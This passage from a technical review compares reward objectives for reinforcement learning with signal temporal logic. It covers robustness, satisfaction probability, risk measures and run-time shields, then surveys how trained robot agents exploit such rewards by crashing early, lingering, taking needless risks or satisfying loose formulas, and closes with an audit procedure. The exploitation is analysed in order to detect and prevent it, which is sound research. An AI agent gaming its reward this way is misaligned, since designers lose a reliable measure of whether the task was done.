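Suppose policy A always has a robustness of 0.1. Policy B has a robustness of 2 with probability 0.6 and −0.5 otherwise. B's expected robustness is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0, ten times A's, but B fails in 40% of runs and A never fails.

Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2013), in *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models*, split expected robustness into parts that make this easier to see:

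expected robustness = p × (average robustness of successful runs) + (1 − p) × (average robustness of failed runs)

where p is the satisfaction probability. A policy can raise the total by succeeding more often, by succeeding with larger margins, or by failing less badly. B makes up for frequent failures with large margins.

Clipping the scores to between −0.1 and 0.1 reverses the ranking. A still averages 0.1, and B averages 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. In general, if every score is at least c away from zero, clipping at ±c gives an average of c(2p − 1), so the policy with the highest satisfaction probability has the highest average. Capping only the positive scores at 0.3 also works here, because B's average drops to −0.02, but it doesn't work when failures are near misses. For example, a policy that scores 0.3 in 80% of runs and −0.01 in the rest averages 0.238, still more than A.

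Bartocci and colleagues studied a simulated chemical system in which the number of molecules of one substance settles at either a low or a high level. The formula required the number to reach 300 within 10 time units and then stay there for 15. About 46% of runs satisfied it, with an average robustness of 170. The failed runs averaged −240, and the overall average was −53, which is far from the average of either group. The satisfaction probability does not show the split either, because a system that hovers around 300 could succeed equally often. A designer should therefore look at the whole distribution of robustness values.

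In this system, the two objectives usually rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.84 when Bartocci and colleagues varied the threshold of 300 and 0.97 when they varied a reaction rate. This is little reassurance for someone training an agent, because training searches for the policy with the highest average, which may be one like B.

### A proposition that the objectives agree

Jones and colleagues argue that maximising expected robustness also maximises satisfaction probability for some formulas of the form "eventually[0,T] ψ". They divide the map into regions and treat a short history of regions as one state. Their proposition makes three assumptions:

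1. For each state, either all the trajectories that pass through its regions satisfy ψ or none do.
2. Robustness has a lower and an upper limit.
3. States closer to the satisfying set, or deeper inside it, score better. For any threshold, such a state is at least as likely to exceed it as a state further out.

In their proof, Jones and colleagues write expected robustness as pS − (1 − p)F, where p is the probability of success, S is the average margin of successful runs, and F is the average shortfall of failed ones. The slope with respect to p is S + F, which is positive, so they conclude that a policy with higher expected robustness also has a higher p. This assumes that S and F stay fixed, but changing the policy usually changes them too.

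A counterexample that is not in the paper shows that the assumptions don't prevent this. A robot is outside a region and has two steps left. One route always takes it to a shallow corner of the region, where its robustness is 0.1 and it doesn't have time to go deeper. The other route takes it to the middle with probability 0.6, for a robustness of 2. Otherwise it ends up in a dead end outside the region, with a robustness of −0.5 and no time to try again. All three assumptions hold, and the routes have the same scores as policies A and B. The route with the higher expected robustness fails 40% of the time, so the proposition is false as stated.

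The argument holds if S and F are the same for every policy. Tight clipping sets both to the clipping limit, which is why it reversed the ranking of A and B.

### Partial credit during training

Experiments still give a good reason to train on robustness. Jones and colleagues, and later Aksaray and colleagues, trained simulated robots on each objective for the same number of episodes:

| Study and task | Objective | Satisfied formula | Mean robustness |
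|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, reach a region and then stay out of it | Probability | 100% | 0.229 |
| | Robustness | 100% | 0.262 |
| Jones and colleagues, keep visiting two kinds of region | Probability | 0% | −0.643 |
| | Robustness | 100% | 0.105 |
| Aksaray and colleagues, reach a region | Probability | 99.9% | 0.523 |
| | Robustness | 100% | 1.497 |
| Aksaray and colleagues, keep visiting two regions | Probability | 73.2% | 0.084 |
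| | Robustness | 93.6% | 0.422 |

Both objectives led to almost certain success on the reaching tasks. In the Aksaray study, the robot trained on robustness also went to the deepest cell of the region, which explains its higher mean.

The repeated-visit tasks were harder. In the Aksaray study, the robot on the 4 × 4 grid from the previous section had to visit regions A and B within every two-step window starting between steps 0 and 12. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.93. Aksaray and colleagues trained for 2,000 episodes on each objective, then tested the policies on 500 trajectories.

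The agent trained on satisfaction probability succeeded less often than the one trained on robustness, so it had not found the policy that maximises that probability. Both papers explain this by the partial credit that robustness gives for near misses, such as almost alternating between the regions. Without that credit, the algorithm searches more or less at random until its first success.

The results therefore show that robustness can be easier to learn from, but not that the two objectives have the same best policy. In the Aksaray study, the learning rate in episode k was 0.95ᵏ, which fell below 0.01 by episode 100, so most of the learning had to happen early. This favours a reward that gives useful feedback before the first success. The papers report only one trained policy for each objective and task, so luck in training may explain part of the gap.

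### What exponential rewards maximise

Aksaray and colleagues trained on the per-step rewards described in the previous section, e^(βρ) for an outer "eventually" and −e^(−βρ) for an outer "always", rather than directly on expected robustness. They state that a policy maximising the expected sum of these rewards has an expected robustness within ln(n)/β of the maximum, where n is the number of scored steps.

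The proof treats maximising the mean of the exponential sum as equivalent to maximising the mean of its logarithm. This holds if each policy has only one possible outcome, but not if outcomes are random. The following calculation, which is not from the paper, uses an "eventually" formula with β = 10 and two scored steps. The first step's score is the same for both policies and too low to affect the comparison. At the second step, one policy always scores 0.5, and the other scores 1 or −0.5 with equal probability.

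| | Always 0.5 | Even chance of 1 or −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected robustness | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Expected "eventually" reward | e⁵ ≈ 148 | (e¹⁰ + e⁻⁵)/2 ≈ 11,013 |

The agent takes the gamble and loses 0.25 in expected robustness, although the stated bound on the loss is only ln(2)/10 ≈ 0.07. It also fails half the time, even though it could always succeed. A larger β widens the gap between the loss and the bound, because the bound shrinks towards zero while the agent still takes the gamble. The experiments used β = 50.

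We can measure how strongly the reward favours gambles by finding the certain score that earns the same expected reward. With β = 10, the even chance of 1 or −0.5 is equivalent to a certain score of ln(11,013)/10 ≈ 0.93, close to the best outcome. The agent would also choose a 1% chance of 1 over a certain 0.5, since 0.01 × e¹⁰ ≈ 220 is more than e⁵ ≈ 148.

For an "always" formula, the sum of the rewards is negative, so the logarithm in the proof is undefined. Taking minus the logarithm of the sum's absolute value fixes this, but the mean and the logarithm still can't be swapped. The "always" reward has the opposite bias, towards caution. If the first step's score is too high to affect the minimum, the certain 0.5 earns −e⁻⁵ ≈ −0.007 and the gamble averages about −74, so the agent correctly chooses the certain score. But the same bias can make the agent prefer a policy that always fails to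 one that usually succeeds. A policy that always scores −0.1 earns −e¹ ≈ −2.7, while one that scores 1 in 95% of runs and −0.5 in the rest averages about −7.4.

The reward meant to maximise satisfaction probability has a related problem. For an "always" formula, it is about −1 for each window in which the inner formula fails and almost 0 for each window in which it holds, so the agent minimises the expected number of failed windows. It would therefore prefer a policy with exactly one failed window in every run, which earns about −1 and never satisfies the formula, to a policy with four failed windows in half of its runs, which earns about −2 on average but satisfies the formula half the time. So the 73.2% and 93.6% in the Aksaray study are a comparison of two substitutes for the stated objectives. The robustness reward's strong penalty for bad violations may have contributed to the gap, along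 with partial credit.

Jones and colleagues avoided exponentials, but the learning rule in their convergence proof also takes an average at the wrong point in the calculation. For "eventually", the rule takes the larger of the current score and the expected best later score. Suppose the robot scores 0.3 now, and after one uneventful step it will have an even chance of scoring 1 or −0.5. The expected later score is 0.25, so the rule gives 0.3. But robustness for "eventually" is the best score reached, which is 1 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, so the expected robustness is (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65.

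Rewarding the change in prefix robustness has neither problem. Without discounting, the expected sum of those rewards is the expected robustness minus a constant.

### Requiring a minimum satisfaction probability

A designer who wants both large margins and reliable success can maximise one and set a minimum for the other. A chance constraint requires the formula to hold with at least a chosen probability. In *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints*, Farahani, Majumdar and colleagues (2017) maximise expected robustness minus a control cost, subject to such a constraint. They recommend putting a formula in the objective if the system should satisfy it robustly, and in the constraint if only satisfaction matters.

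Their controller plans with a linear model of the system and replans after every step. To make the constraint easy to compute, it replaces the limit on the whole formula with stricter limits on individual predicates. Suppose the delivery robot may come too close to the person in at most 5% of runs. Limiting the risk to 1% at each of the five steps is enough, because the total risk can't exceed the sum of the risks at each step. If the clearance margin is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, its mean at every step must then be at least 2.33 × 0.1 ≈ 0.23 m.

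Farahani and colleagues tested the method on a simulated heating system that had to keep an occupied room above a reference temperature with 90% probability. The controller used 2.5 kWh of fan energy on average, compared with 12.2 kWh for a controller that planned for the worst case. None of the 200 simulated runs violated the requirement, although the constraint allowed up to 10% to fail. The approximation was therefore much stricter than necessary, and a looser one might have saved more energy.

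A learning agent has no such model, so it has to estimate the satisfaction probability from its runs. One standard approach adds λ to the return whenever a run satisfies the formula. The training program raises λ while the measured success rate is below the target and lowers it when the rate is above. The main reward can then be for something else, such as saving battery power, with the STL formula as a constraint. The constrained MDP of Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo has this form.

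Bartocci and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty from the expected robustness, equal to a fixed weight times the shortfall from the target probability. With a target of 75%, policy B falls short by 0.15, so it still beats policy A unless the weight is above (1.0 − 0.1)/0.15 = 6. The weight therefore has to be large enough for the scale of the robustness scores. In their test on the chemical system, the search ended at a setting where every run satisfied the formula. The constraint never conflicted with expected robustness, so the test doesn't show how well the penalty handles a conflict.

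Even under an exact constraint, the best policy may deliberately take the riskier route, B, in most runs. If the agent can choose at random between A and B at the start of each run, it can use B 62.5% of the time and still succeed in 75% of runs. This raises its expected robustness to 0.66, compared with 0.1 for A alone. A designer who objects to this behavior should set a higher target or choose a different objective.

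### Measuring the worst runs

A satisfaction probability of 95% does not measure how badly the other 5% of runs violate the specification. Tail-risk measures, which come from finance, describe the worst part of the robustness distribution. With signs chosen so that higher is better, the value-at-risk of robustness at the 95% level is the highest score that at least 95% of runs reach. The conditional value-at-risk is the average score over the worst 5% of runs.

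Suppose the delivery robot scores 0.3 in 96% of runs but gets stuck 4 m from the goal in the other 4%, for a score of −3. Its value-at-risk at the 95% level is 0.3, the same as if it never got stuck. Its conditional value-at-risk is (0.04 × −3 + 0.01 × 0.3)/0.05 = −2.34.

Lindemann, Matni and Pappas (2022), in *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes*, used value-at-risk to compare six planned paths for a hospital robot. The robot had to make two deliveries while avoiding two areas where people might be, and it knew the positions of those areas only approximately. From 6,500 simulated runs of each path, they computed lower bounds on the robustness score that the path reaches with a given probability, and each bound holds with at least 99.9% confidence.

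| Path | Robustness if positions are known | 90% level | 95% level | 97.5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.15 | −0.336 | −0.395 | −0.539 |
| 2 | 0.01 | −0.162 | −0.220 | −0.336 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.170 | 0.121 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.190 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.149 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.249 |

Ordinary robustness doesn't distinguish paths 3 to 6. Path 3 is worse than the others at the 90% level, but paths 4, 5 and 6 differ only at the 97.5% level, where path 6 is clearly the safest. The designer has to choose the level before comparing policies, because the ranking can depend on it. At a 50% level, for example, policy B would score 2 and beat policy A.

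High levels also require many runs. The method adds a safety allowance of √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) to the level, where N is the number of runs and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The sum must not exceed 100%. With δ = 0.001, this requires at least 1,521 runs for the 95% level, 6,081 for 97.5% and about 38,000 for 99%.

The follow-up paper *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) adds conditional value-at-risk and continuous time, and uses risk to choose among four neural-network controllers that keep a simulated car in its lane. Both papers use the risk measure to compare finished paths or controllers, not as a training objective. An agent could maximise conditional value-at-risk directly, but at the 95% level only about one episode in twenty would affect the estimate, so learning would probably need much more data.

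### Conformal prediction and run-time shields

Conformal prediction turns past errors or scores into a bound on the next one. For example, suppose a finished policy is run 99 times and the robustness scores are sorted. There is at least a 95% chance that the next run will score no lower than the fifth-lowest score. This needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the new run has to come from the same conditions as the earlier ones. The 95% is an average over possible sets of 99 runs, so an unlucky set can give a bound that fails more than 5% of the time.

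In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) applied conformal prediction while a controller was running. They trained an agent to control the throttle of a simulated F-16 fighter jet. The agent's reward depended on the airspeed error and on how smoothly the throttle changed, with a bonus for staying within 5% of the target speed. STL was used in a separate program called a shield, not in the reward. The shield checked each action against a formula that required the airspeed to stay close to the target during the last few seconds of the run.

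The shield works in four steps:

1. Before deployment, fit a linear model that predicts the next airspeed, and find the error that 70% of its predictions on held-out data stay within.
2. During the run, use the model to predict the airspeed six steps ahead for each throttle setting that the robot could reach, with this error as the uncertainty.
3. Compute the lowest robustness consistent with each prediction.
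4. Choose a throttle setting for which this value is positive, or the setting with the highest value if none is positive.

Beirami and Islam compared the agent alone, the agent with a simple limit on throttle changes, and the agent with the conformal shield. They used four scenarios with 20 runs per controller. All three controllers satisfied the formula in every run of the two easier scenarios. The two harder scenarios added disturbances such as noise, delays and throttle limits, and the hardest also changed the target speed and used a test model that differed from the training model. The table gives the satisfaction rate, followed by the mean robustness.

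| Requirement | Agent alone | Throttle limit | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3% for the last 6 s | 90%, 0.016 | 95%, 0.021 | 100%, 0.020 |
| Within 2% for the last 5 s | 60%, 0.006 | 75%, 0.017 | 95%, 0.017 |

In the first row, mean robustness and satisfaction rate rank the two protected controllers in opposite order, though the controllers differ by only one run in 20 and 0.001 in robustness. The second row is a clearer example, with equal means but satisfaction rates of 75% and 95%. Beirami and Islam explain that the conformal shield produced fewer negative scores, which the mean doesn't show.

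With 20 runs per controller, the gap between 60% and 95% is unlikely to be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.02), but the gap between 75% and 95% could be (p ≈ 0.18). The conformal shield also slowed the agent under normal conditions. When the target speed changed, the agent settled in 6.3 seconds with the shield and 2.3 seconds without it.

Beirami and Islam measured a 95% success rate on one simulated task and describe the result as a strong probabilistic safety guarantee, but the method guarantees much less than 95% success. Its error bound covers 70% of single-step predictions under normal conditions. Reusing the bound over six steps doesn't give 70% coverage for the whole prediction, and the stress tests deliberately changed those conditions.

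### Choosing an objective

The table compares policies A and B under the main objectives. For the exponential rewards, it gives the guaranteed score that would yield the same expected reward at β = 10.

| Objective | A | B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected robustness | 0.1 | 1.0 | B |
| Satisfaction probability | 100% | 60% | A |
| Expected robustness, clipped at ±0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | A |
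| "Eventually" exponential reward | 0.1 | 1.95 | B |
| "Always" exponential reward | 0.1 | −0.41 | A |
| Value-at-risk, 95% level | 0.1 | −0.5 | A |
| Conditional value-at-risk, 95% level | 0.1 | −0.5 | A |

If every success is equally good, the objective is satisfaction probability. The designer can still start training with robustness, capped on the positive side, so that the agent gets partial credit. Once the agent succeeds regularly, clipping the reward more tightly on both sides brings it closer to satisfaction probability. As with β, this change works best in a few stages.

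A chance constraint fits better when the robot has another goal, such as saving energy, and the formula limits how it may pursue that goal. Conditional value-at-risk needs more data, but it is worth using when some failures are far worse than others. The designer should choose among the trained policies by running each one on new episodes and counting how often it satisfies the original formula. Even 300 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%.

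## Finding and fixing exploitation of the reward

Counting successes on new episodes shows how often a policy satisfies the formula, but not why a policy with a high reward fails or whether the formula omits a requirement. Either problem can be a sign of reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the reward without achieving what the designer wanted.

Sometimes the agent earns a high reward while violating the formula, because the reward doesn't follow the formula closely enough. The designer then has to change the reward calculation. In other cases the agent satisfies the formula but doesn't do what the designer intended, and the designer has to change the formula.

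An agent that has failed to learn can look much like one that is exploiting the reward. To tell them apart, the designer can record one trajectory that does the task properly and score it with the training reward. If that trajectory scores higher than the agent's own, the agent hasn't found the right behaviour, but if it scores lower, the reward is wrong.

### Margin that nobody needs

Robustness keeps rising after a trajectory satisfies the formula, so the agent may use extra time or energy, or take risks, to get deeper into the safe region. Suppose the delivery robot can take either its usual route, with a robustness of 0.3, or a wet ramp. In 90% of runs, the ramp takes it to 0.2 m from the goal and keeps it 1.3 m from the person, so both margins are 0.8. In the other 10%, it slips and stops 1.5 m from the goal, for a robustness of −0.5. The ramp's expected robustness is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1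 × 0.5 = 0.67, so the agent prefers the ramp and fails one run in ten.

Any semantics with uncapped margins lets the agent increase its reward without satisfying the specification more often. Under the minimum, the agent gains only by raising the robustness of the worst conjunct, while under a sum or the arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM), it can gain by raising that of any conjunct. In the logs, mean robustness keeps rising after the satisfaction rate has levelled off or begun to fall, and path length or energy use often rises with it.

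The natural remedy is saturation, which caps the margin that earns reward. With both margins capped at 0.3 m, the ramp averages 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.22 and the usual route scores higher. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021) go further in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*. They give no credit beyond the boundary, so the agent has no reason to keep a buffer against noise.

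A cap also gives all sufficiently safe trajectories the same reward, so the agent may still choose one that wastes energy. A small energy penalty favors the more efficient ones, but the agent can then give up safety margin to save energy. At a penalty of 0.01 per unit of energy, for example, saving 10 units offsets the loss of 0.1 m of margin.

### Paying for a violation with success elsewhere

A plain sum or average of margins, whether over requirements, time steps or episodes, can score a violation of the formula higher than its satisfaction. For example, two requirements with margins of 10 and −1 average 4.5, while two with margins of 1 and 1 average only 1, even though only the second pair satisfies the formula. The minimum ranks the pairs correctly, at −1 and 1, and so does AGM, at −0.5 and 1.

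Capping the margins limits how large a violation a high margin on another requirement can offset, but it doesn't rule violations out. With a cap of 1, margins of 1 and −1 average 0, which is less than the 0.4 an agent gets by satisfying both requirements with margins of 0.4. But margins of 1 and −0.1 average 0.45, so the agent still gets a higher reward for violating one requirement slightly.

*From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) uses a reward of this kind for a four-legged robot. The requirements are grouped into safety, tracking and movement pattern, and a smooth minimum combines the robustness values within each group. The reward is a weighted sum of the tanh of each group's score. The tanh keeps one large margin from dominating the sum, but a high score in one group can still offset a low score in another.

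In a hypothetical example with only the safety and tracking groups, weighted equally, scores of −0.3 for safety and 1.5 for tracking give a reward of −0.29 + 0.91 = 0.61 after rounding, while 0.3 for both gives 0.58. Tripling the safety weight reverses this ranking, but a safety score of −0.01 with tracking at 1.5 still gives 0.88, compared with 0.32 for a safety score of 0.01 with tracking at 0.3. No finite weight solves the problem completely, because a small enough violation barely lowers the reward. The paper reports each formula's robustness next to the total reward, so a designer could spot when better tracking is hiding a safety violation.

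In the logs, one conjunct's robustness stays negative while the total reward climbs. Gating fixes this by giving credit for one requirement only while a more important one holds. A gated reward for the delivery robot is 1 + p if the robot has kept clear of the person and 0 if it hasn't, where progress p rises from 0 at 6 m from the goal to 1 at the edge of the goal region. A robot that has kept clear and is 2 m from the goal scores 1.8, and one that has reached the goal after hitting the person scores 0. Berducci and colleagues use products of scores in a similar way.

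Gating requires the designer to rank the requirements. A pass-or-fail gate gives every violation the same score, so an agent that violates the safety requirement in nearly every early episode learns little about how to avoid violations. The gate must also record past violations or end the episode at the first one. Otherwise, the robot could bump into the person, back away and recover its full score.

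### Neglect that costs nothing

Taking the minimum prevents a large margin from compensating for a small one, but it also hides deterioration in the larger margin, just as shadowing hides improvement. While the delivery robot's goal margin is −3, the robustness stays at −3 even if the clearance margin falls from 1.5 to −0.5, which is a collision.

An agent that eventually reaches the goal will have to fix its clearance from the person, so the neglect may be temporary. It can be permanent if the agent can't satisfy the whole formula. For example, if a closed door stops the robot 2 m from the goal, the best possible robustness is −1 whether or not the robot hits the person.

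The same thing happens over time. Once the robot has come within 0.3 m of the person, which gives a clearance margin of −0.2, it can come that close again at every later step without lowering its score. *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) shows a milder version in a robot that had to stay inside a circular region. Under standard robustness, the robot went to the centre and then steered away from it, because its starting position had already limited its score. With AGM or the paper's own method, it stayed near the centre. The paper tested a controller that planned the robot's movements as it went, not a trained agent.

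This problem shows up in the logs as conjuncts whose scores drift or fall while the combined score is flat or rising. One simple remedy adds the average of the conjuncts' negative parts to the minimum. At the closed door, the robot then scores −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 if it keeps clear and −1 − 0.75 = −1.75 if it collides. The sign is still correct, because the extra term is zero when every conjunct holds. But when several conjuncts fail, the agent may slightly worsen the lowest score to improve the others. The support for this remedy is arithmetic rather than experimental.

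A hard constraint is safer than a reward term for a requirement that the agent must never neglect. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) keeps the STL formula out of the reward, so the reward has no safety term for the agent to exploit. The method aims to satisfy the formula in every episode, including during training. In one example, a drone earns rewards for flying over areas it has to watch, while the formula requires it to visit a charging station regularly. The method relies on the strong assumption that the robot's velocity directly follows its commands, which doesn't hold for a vehicle that needs several metres to brake.

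### Lingering and ending early

Some per-step rewards equal the current margin, and the return is their sum. If the delivery robot's reward at each step is the smaller of its two margins, its successful trajectory has a return of −3 − 2 − 1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = −5.4. If hitting a wall ends the episode, a robot that hits one at step 1, when it is 3 m from the goal, has a return of −3 − 2 = −5, which is 0.4 higher than the return for delivering the parcel.

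Ending the episode early increases the total reward whenever the remaining margins would sum to less than zero. An untrained agent is especially likely to learn to do this because it hasn't yet discovered the positive margins near the goal.

Positive margins, by contrast, can give the robot a reason never to finish. If the episode ends when the robot hands over the parcel, a robot with both margins at 0.4 or more receives a reward of at least 0.4 for every step it waits, for a total of at least 20 over fifty steps.

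Adding a constant to every reward removes the incentive to crash early but creates an incentive to wait near the goal. With 5 added to each step, the crash earns 5 and the successful delivery earns 19.6, but waiting near the goal earns at least 5.4 per step. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's windowed reward for the cart-pole lies between 0 and 1, so ending the episode early never increases the total reward. This suits a task that should continue for as long as possible, but not one that the agent should finish.

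Discounting can make an agent linger even when its only reward comes at the end of the episode. With γ = 0.99, a final robustness of −1 is discounted to −0.37 if the episode lasts 100 steps and to −0.007 if it lasts 500. An agent that is likely to fail can therefore raise its return by prolonging the episode.

The designer can detect these problems by logging each episode's length and why it ended. A growing share of short episodes that end in crashes points to one problem, and a growing share of episodes that run out of time near the goal points to the other.

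A termination rule can remove the incentive to crash early by making every episode count for the same number of steps. After a crash, the program adds the lowest allowed margin to the return for each remaining step. At −5 per step, the early crash's return becomes −5 − 15 = −20. Such large penalties can make the agent too cautious and are harder for the critic to learn. The other option is to reward changes in prefix robustness, whose undiscounted total depends on the final score, not the number of steps. This needs the extra memory described earlier, and a crash can still go unpenalized if another conjunct has a lower margin.

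### Predicates that miss the intent

The delivery robot's goal predicate measures straight-line distance. If the robot stops 0.6 m from the goal on the wrong side of a glass partition, its goal margin is 0.4 and the formula counts the parcel as delivered. Suppose the person-tracking software reports a distance of 10 m when it detects nobody. The robot can then raise its clearance margin to 9.5 by turning its camera away from people.

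Published formulas can also leave out part of the task. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* trained a Baxter robot to put bread in a toaster. The formula required the gripper to avoid the table and the toaster, reach the slot, stay closed until then and stay open afterwards. No predicate refers to the bread, so an empty gripper could satisfy the formula.

One part of the toaster formula requires the gripper to stay open from the next step on if it reaches the slot. An "if … then" requirement holds automatically when its condition never comes true. Its robustness is the larger of the margin by which the condition fails and the robustness of the consequence. A gripper 0.5 m outside the slot region would score 0.5 on this part without ever opening, and more if it moved further away. The formula closes this loophole by separately requiring the gripper to eventually reach the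 slot.

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's cart-pole formula also has a gap. A cart that drifts steadily at 0.009 always meets the requirement that its speed eventually drop below 0.01. Only the separate limit on the cart's position restricts the drift.

Such failures come from the formula, so they can occur under all the semantics in this field and under a reward based on satisfaction probability. Because the robustness logs look normal, the designer needs an independent measure, such as the number of parcels people receive or the distances recorded by an overhead camera.

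The remedy is to rewrite the predicate. It could use the distance along a path the robot can drive, or a load sensor reading that confirms the handover. Either change may require new sensors, and a load sensor that registers only "parcel" or "no parcel" gives the agent no guidance before the handover. The designer also has to retrain the agent and can't compare the new scores with the old ones.

Designers can partly check a formula before training by scoring it on recorded expert behaviour. The four-legged robot study used a language model to propose formulas and scored them on 50 expert trajectories for each type of movement. It dropped any formula whose median robustness was negative, meaning that the experts violated it at more than half of the points checked. This catches formulas that are too strict or wrong, but not ones that are too weak, because good behaviour satisfies those as well.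 To catch weak formulas, the designer can write a few bad trajectories by hand, such as one that stops behind the glass, and check that each one violates the formula.

### Auditing a trained agent

An audit needs measurements that the agent was not trained to improve. The following procedure covers all five mechanisms.

1. **Prepare the evaluator.** Use the exact formula with the plain minimum and maximum, and leave out caps, smoothing and shaping. Test the program on trajectories with known answers, such as the delivery robot's 0.3. This matters because several published formulas for robustness contain misprints. Choose at least one measure of the intent that doesn't come from the formula.
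2. **Run new episodes at regular checkpoints.** Use starting conditions and random seeds that played no part in training, and run the policy as it will run in use. Berducci and colleagues evaluated their agents on 10 episodes every 10,000 training steps, and on 50 episodes after training. Ten episodes are enough to follow a trend but not to approve a policy, since one that succeeds 80% of the time has an 11% chance of passing all ten.
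3. **Log every conjunct.** For each episode, record the robustness of each conjunct, the conjunct and time step that decided the score, the energy used, the episode's length and the reason it ended.
4. **Compare the reward with the satisfaction rate.** If the reward rises between two checkpoints while the satisfaction rate falls, the agent is improving at something other than the task. Keep the checkpoint with the best satisfaction rate, not the one with the highest reward. Mean robustness can't replace the satisfaction rate, as Beirami and Islam found when two controllers had equal means but different rates. Bozkurt and colleagues also use expected robustness only as an additional measure.
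5. **Watch the extreme episodes.** Start with the violations that earned the highest reward, which expose faults in the scoring. Then watch the successes that earned the most, which may reveal behaviour that satisfies the formula in an unintended way.
6. **Search for conditions that cause a violation.** Random episodes may miss a rare combination, such as a person who turns back just as the robot passes. Falsification tools look for such cases deliberately.
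7. **Change one thing and repeat the audit.** If an audit measure becomes part of the new reward, replace it with another, because the agent will now learn to raise it.

OGAN, the falsification algorithm of Peltomäki and Porres, treats the robot and its policy as a black box. For the delivery robot, the input could be the person's walking path and the amount of wheel slip. OGAN first runs a few random tests and records their robustness. It trains one neural network to predict robustness from the input, and a second to produce inputs for which the first predicts a violation. It then runs a promising input on the real system, adds the result to its data and retrains both networks. It repeats these steps until it has run all the tests it is allowed.

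Any violation the search finds is real, but the search can miss faults, so finding none doesn't prove that the policy has none. OGAN also assumes that the same input always gives the same output, so a stochastic policy needs either a fixed seed or its noise included in the input. The designer should limit the inputs to plausible conditions, since no policy can keep clear of a person who runs straight at the robot. Searching on each conjunct separately also helps, because the minimum reflects only the conjunct closest to failing, even when others are close too.

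Falsification normally searches for runs that violate the formula, so it doesn't look for unintended behavior that the formula allows. To find such behavior, the designer can write a second formula for the intended outcome, such as "the person receives the parcel", and search for runs that satisfy the first formula but violate the second.

*ROVER* (2025) divides a similar cycle between regulators and designers. The regulators score recorded runs of a robot's policy against a set of STL formulas, using several summaries of robustness and the percentage of runs that satisfy each formula. They combine the results into one weighted safety score. The designers then change the reward and retrain the policy. In one comparison, the satisfaction percentage rose from 30% to 83%. The revised reward includes the safety score, so the later figure is no longer an independent test of the policy. A weighted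 total can again hide a failure on one formula when the policy does well on others.

### What trained agents have actually done

The evidence for the five mechanisms is uneven, and much of it comes from agents with other kinds of reward.

| Mechanism | Observed | Derived only |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus margin | Agents trained on robustness went to the deepest part of a region, without harm | Taking extra risks for more margin |
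| Compensation | No clear case | Accepting a violation to raise a sum or average |
| Free deterioration | A planning controller left the centre of its region | The same behaviour in a trained agent |
| Summed margins | Agents with hand-set rewards drifted or parked until time ran out | Lingering or crashing early under summed robustness |
| Poor predicates | Cart-pole agents drifted while meeting the conditions of a hand-made reward | The empty gripper and the glass partition |

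The cart-pole drift that Balakrishnan and Deshmukh reported appears in two rows because it illustrates both summed rewards and poor predicates. They measured how long the agent with the STL reward kept the pole up but not how much its cart drifted, so the experiment doesn't show whether that reward fixed the drift. The parked agents come from the reward-machine test of Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, where they stopped near the first region. In that test, STL formulas defined the events, but the designer chose the rewards. There appears to be no published case of an agent that crashed early to escape negative robustness rewards.

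The closest result to exploitation of a robustness reward comes from Berducci and colleagues. They trained agents on five simulated tasks with several rewards, two of which used robustness. One was the robustness of the whole episode, and the other used Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's windows. The table gives the percentage of test episodes that were safe, then the percentage that were safe and reached the target.

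| Task | Whole-episode robustness | Windowed robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a lap | 38%, 32% | 0%, 0% |
| Following a car | 94%, 12% | 31%, 0% |
| Lunar lander with an obstacle | 92%, 0% | 51%, 49% |
| Two-legged walker | 96%, 45% | 21%, 0% |
| Two-legged walker, rough ground | 98%, 0% | 55%, 0% |

Some agents rushed unsafely towards the target, while others stayed safe but never finished. Berducci and colleagues think that one dominant requirement masked the others, even after suitable scaling. This explanation fits the pattern of free deterioration, but they did not test it by changing only the rule that combines the requirements.

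The lander with the whole-episode reward probably failed to learn the task. Standard robustness is sound, so a landing that met every requirement would have scored higher than any of its failures. The agents also trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which rewards an agent for postponing a negative final score. A lander that hovers until time runs out would be safe but never reach its target, although the study doesn't say whether this is what happened. The windowed reward is a sum of local scores, so its best policy may be unsafe. Scoring a good reference trajectory with each reward would settle whether learning or the reward caused each failure.

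The searches guided by AGM that settled on an infeasible solution may be another case, if Varnai and Dimarogonas are right about the cause.

### Do logical rewards prevent reward hacking?

Early work presented temporal logic as an answer to reward hacking. The 2016 version of *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* argues that robots can exploit improvised rewards, and proposes a formal language for stating what the designer wants. In 2020, *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* said that temporal logics had "addressed" the problem.

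Some hand-made rewards can be exploited. The 2016 paper compared robustness with a reward for a robot arm that subtracted a multiple of the distance to the goal and added a multiple of the distances to two obstacles. If both multiples are 1, the arm can raise its reward by 1 by moving one unit further from the goal and from both obstacles. The researchers had to search for multiples that worked. Robustness doesn't have this fault, because moving away from the goal lowers the worst margin.

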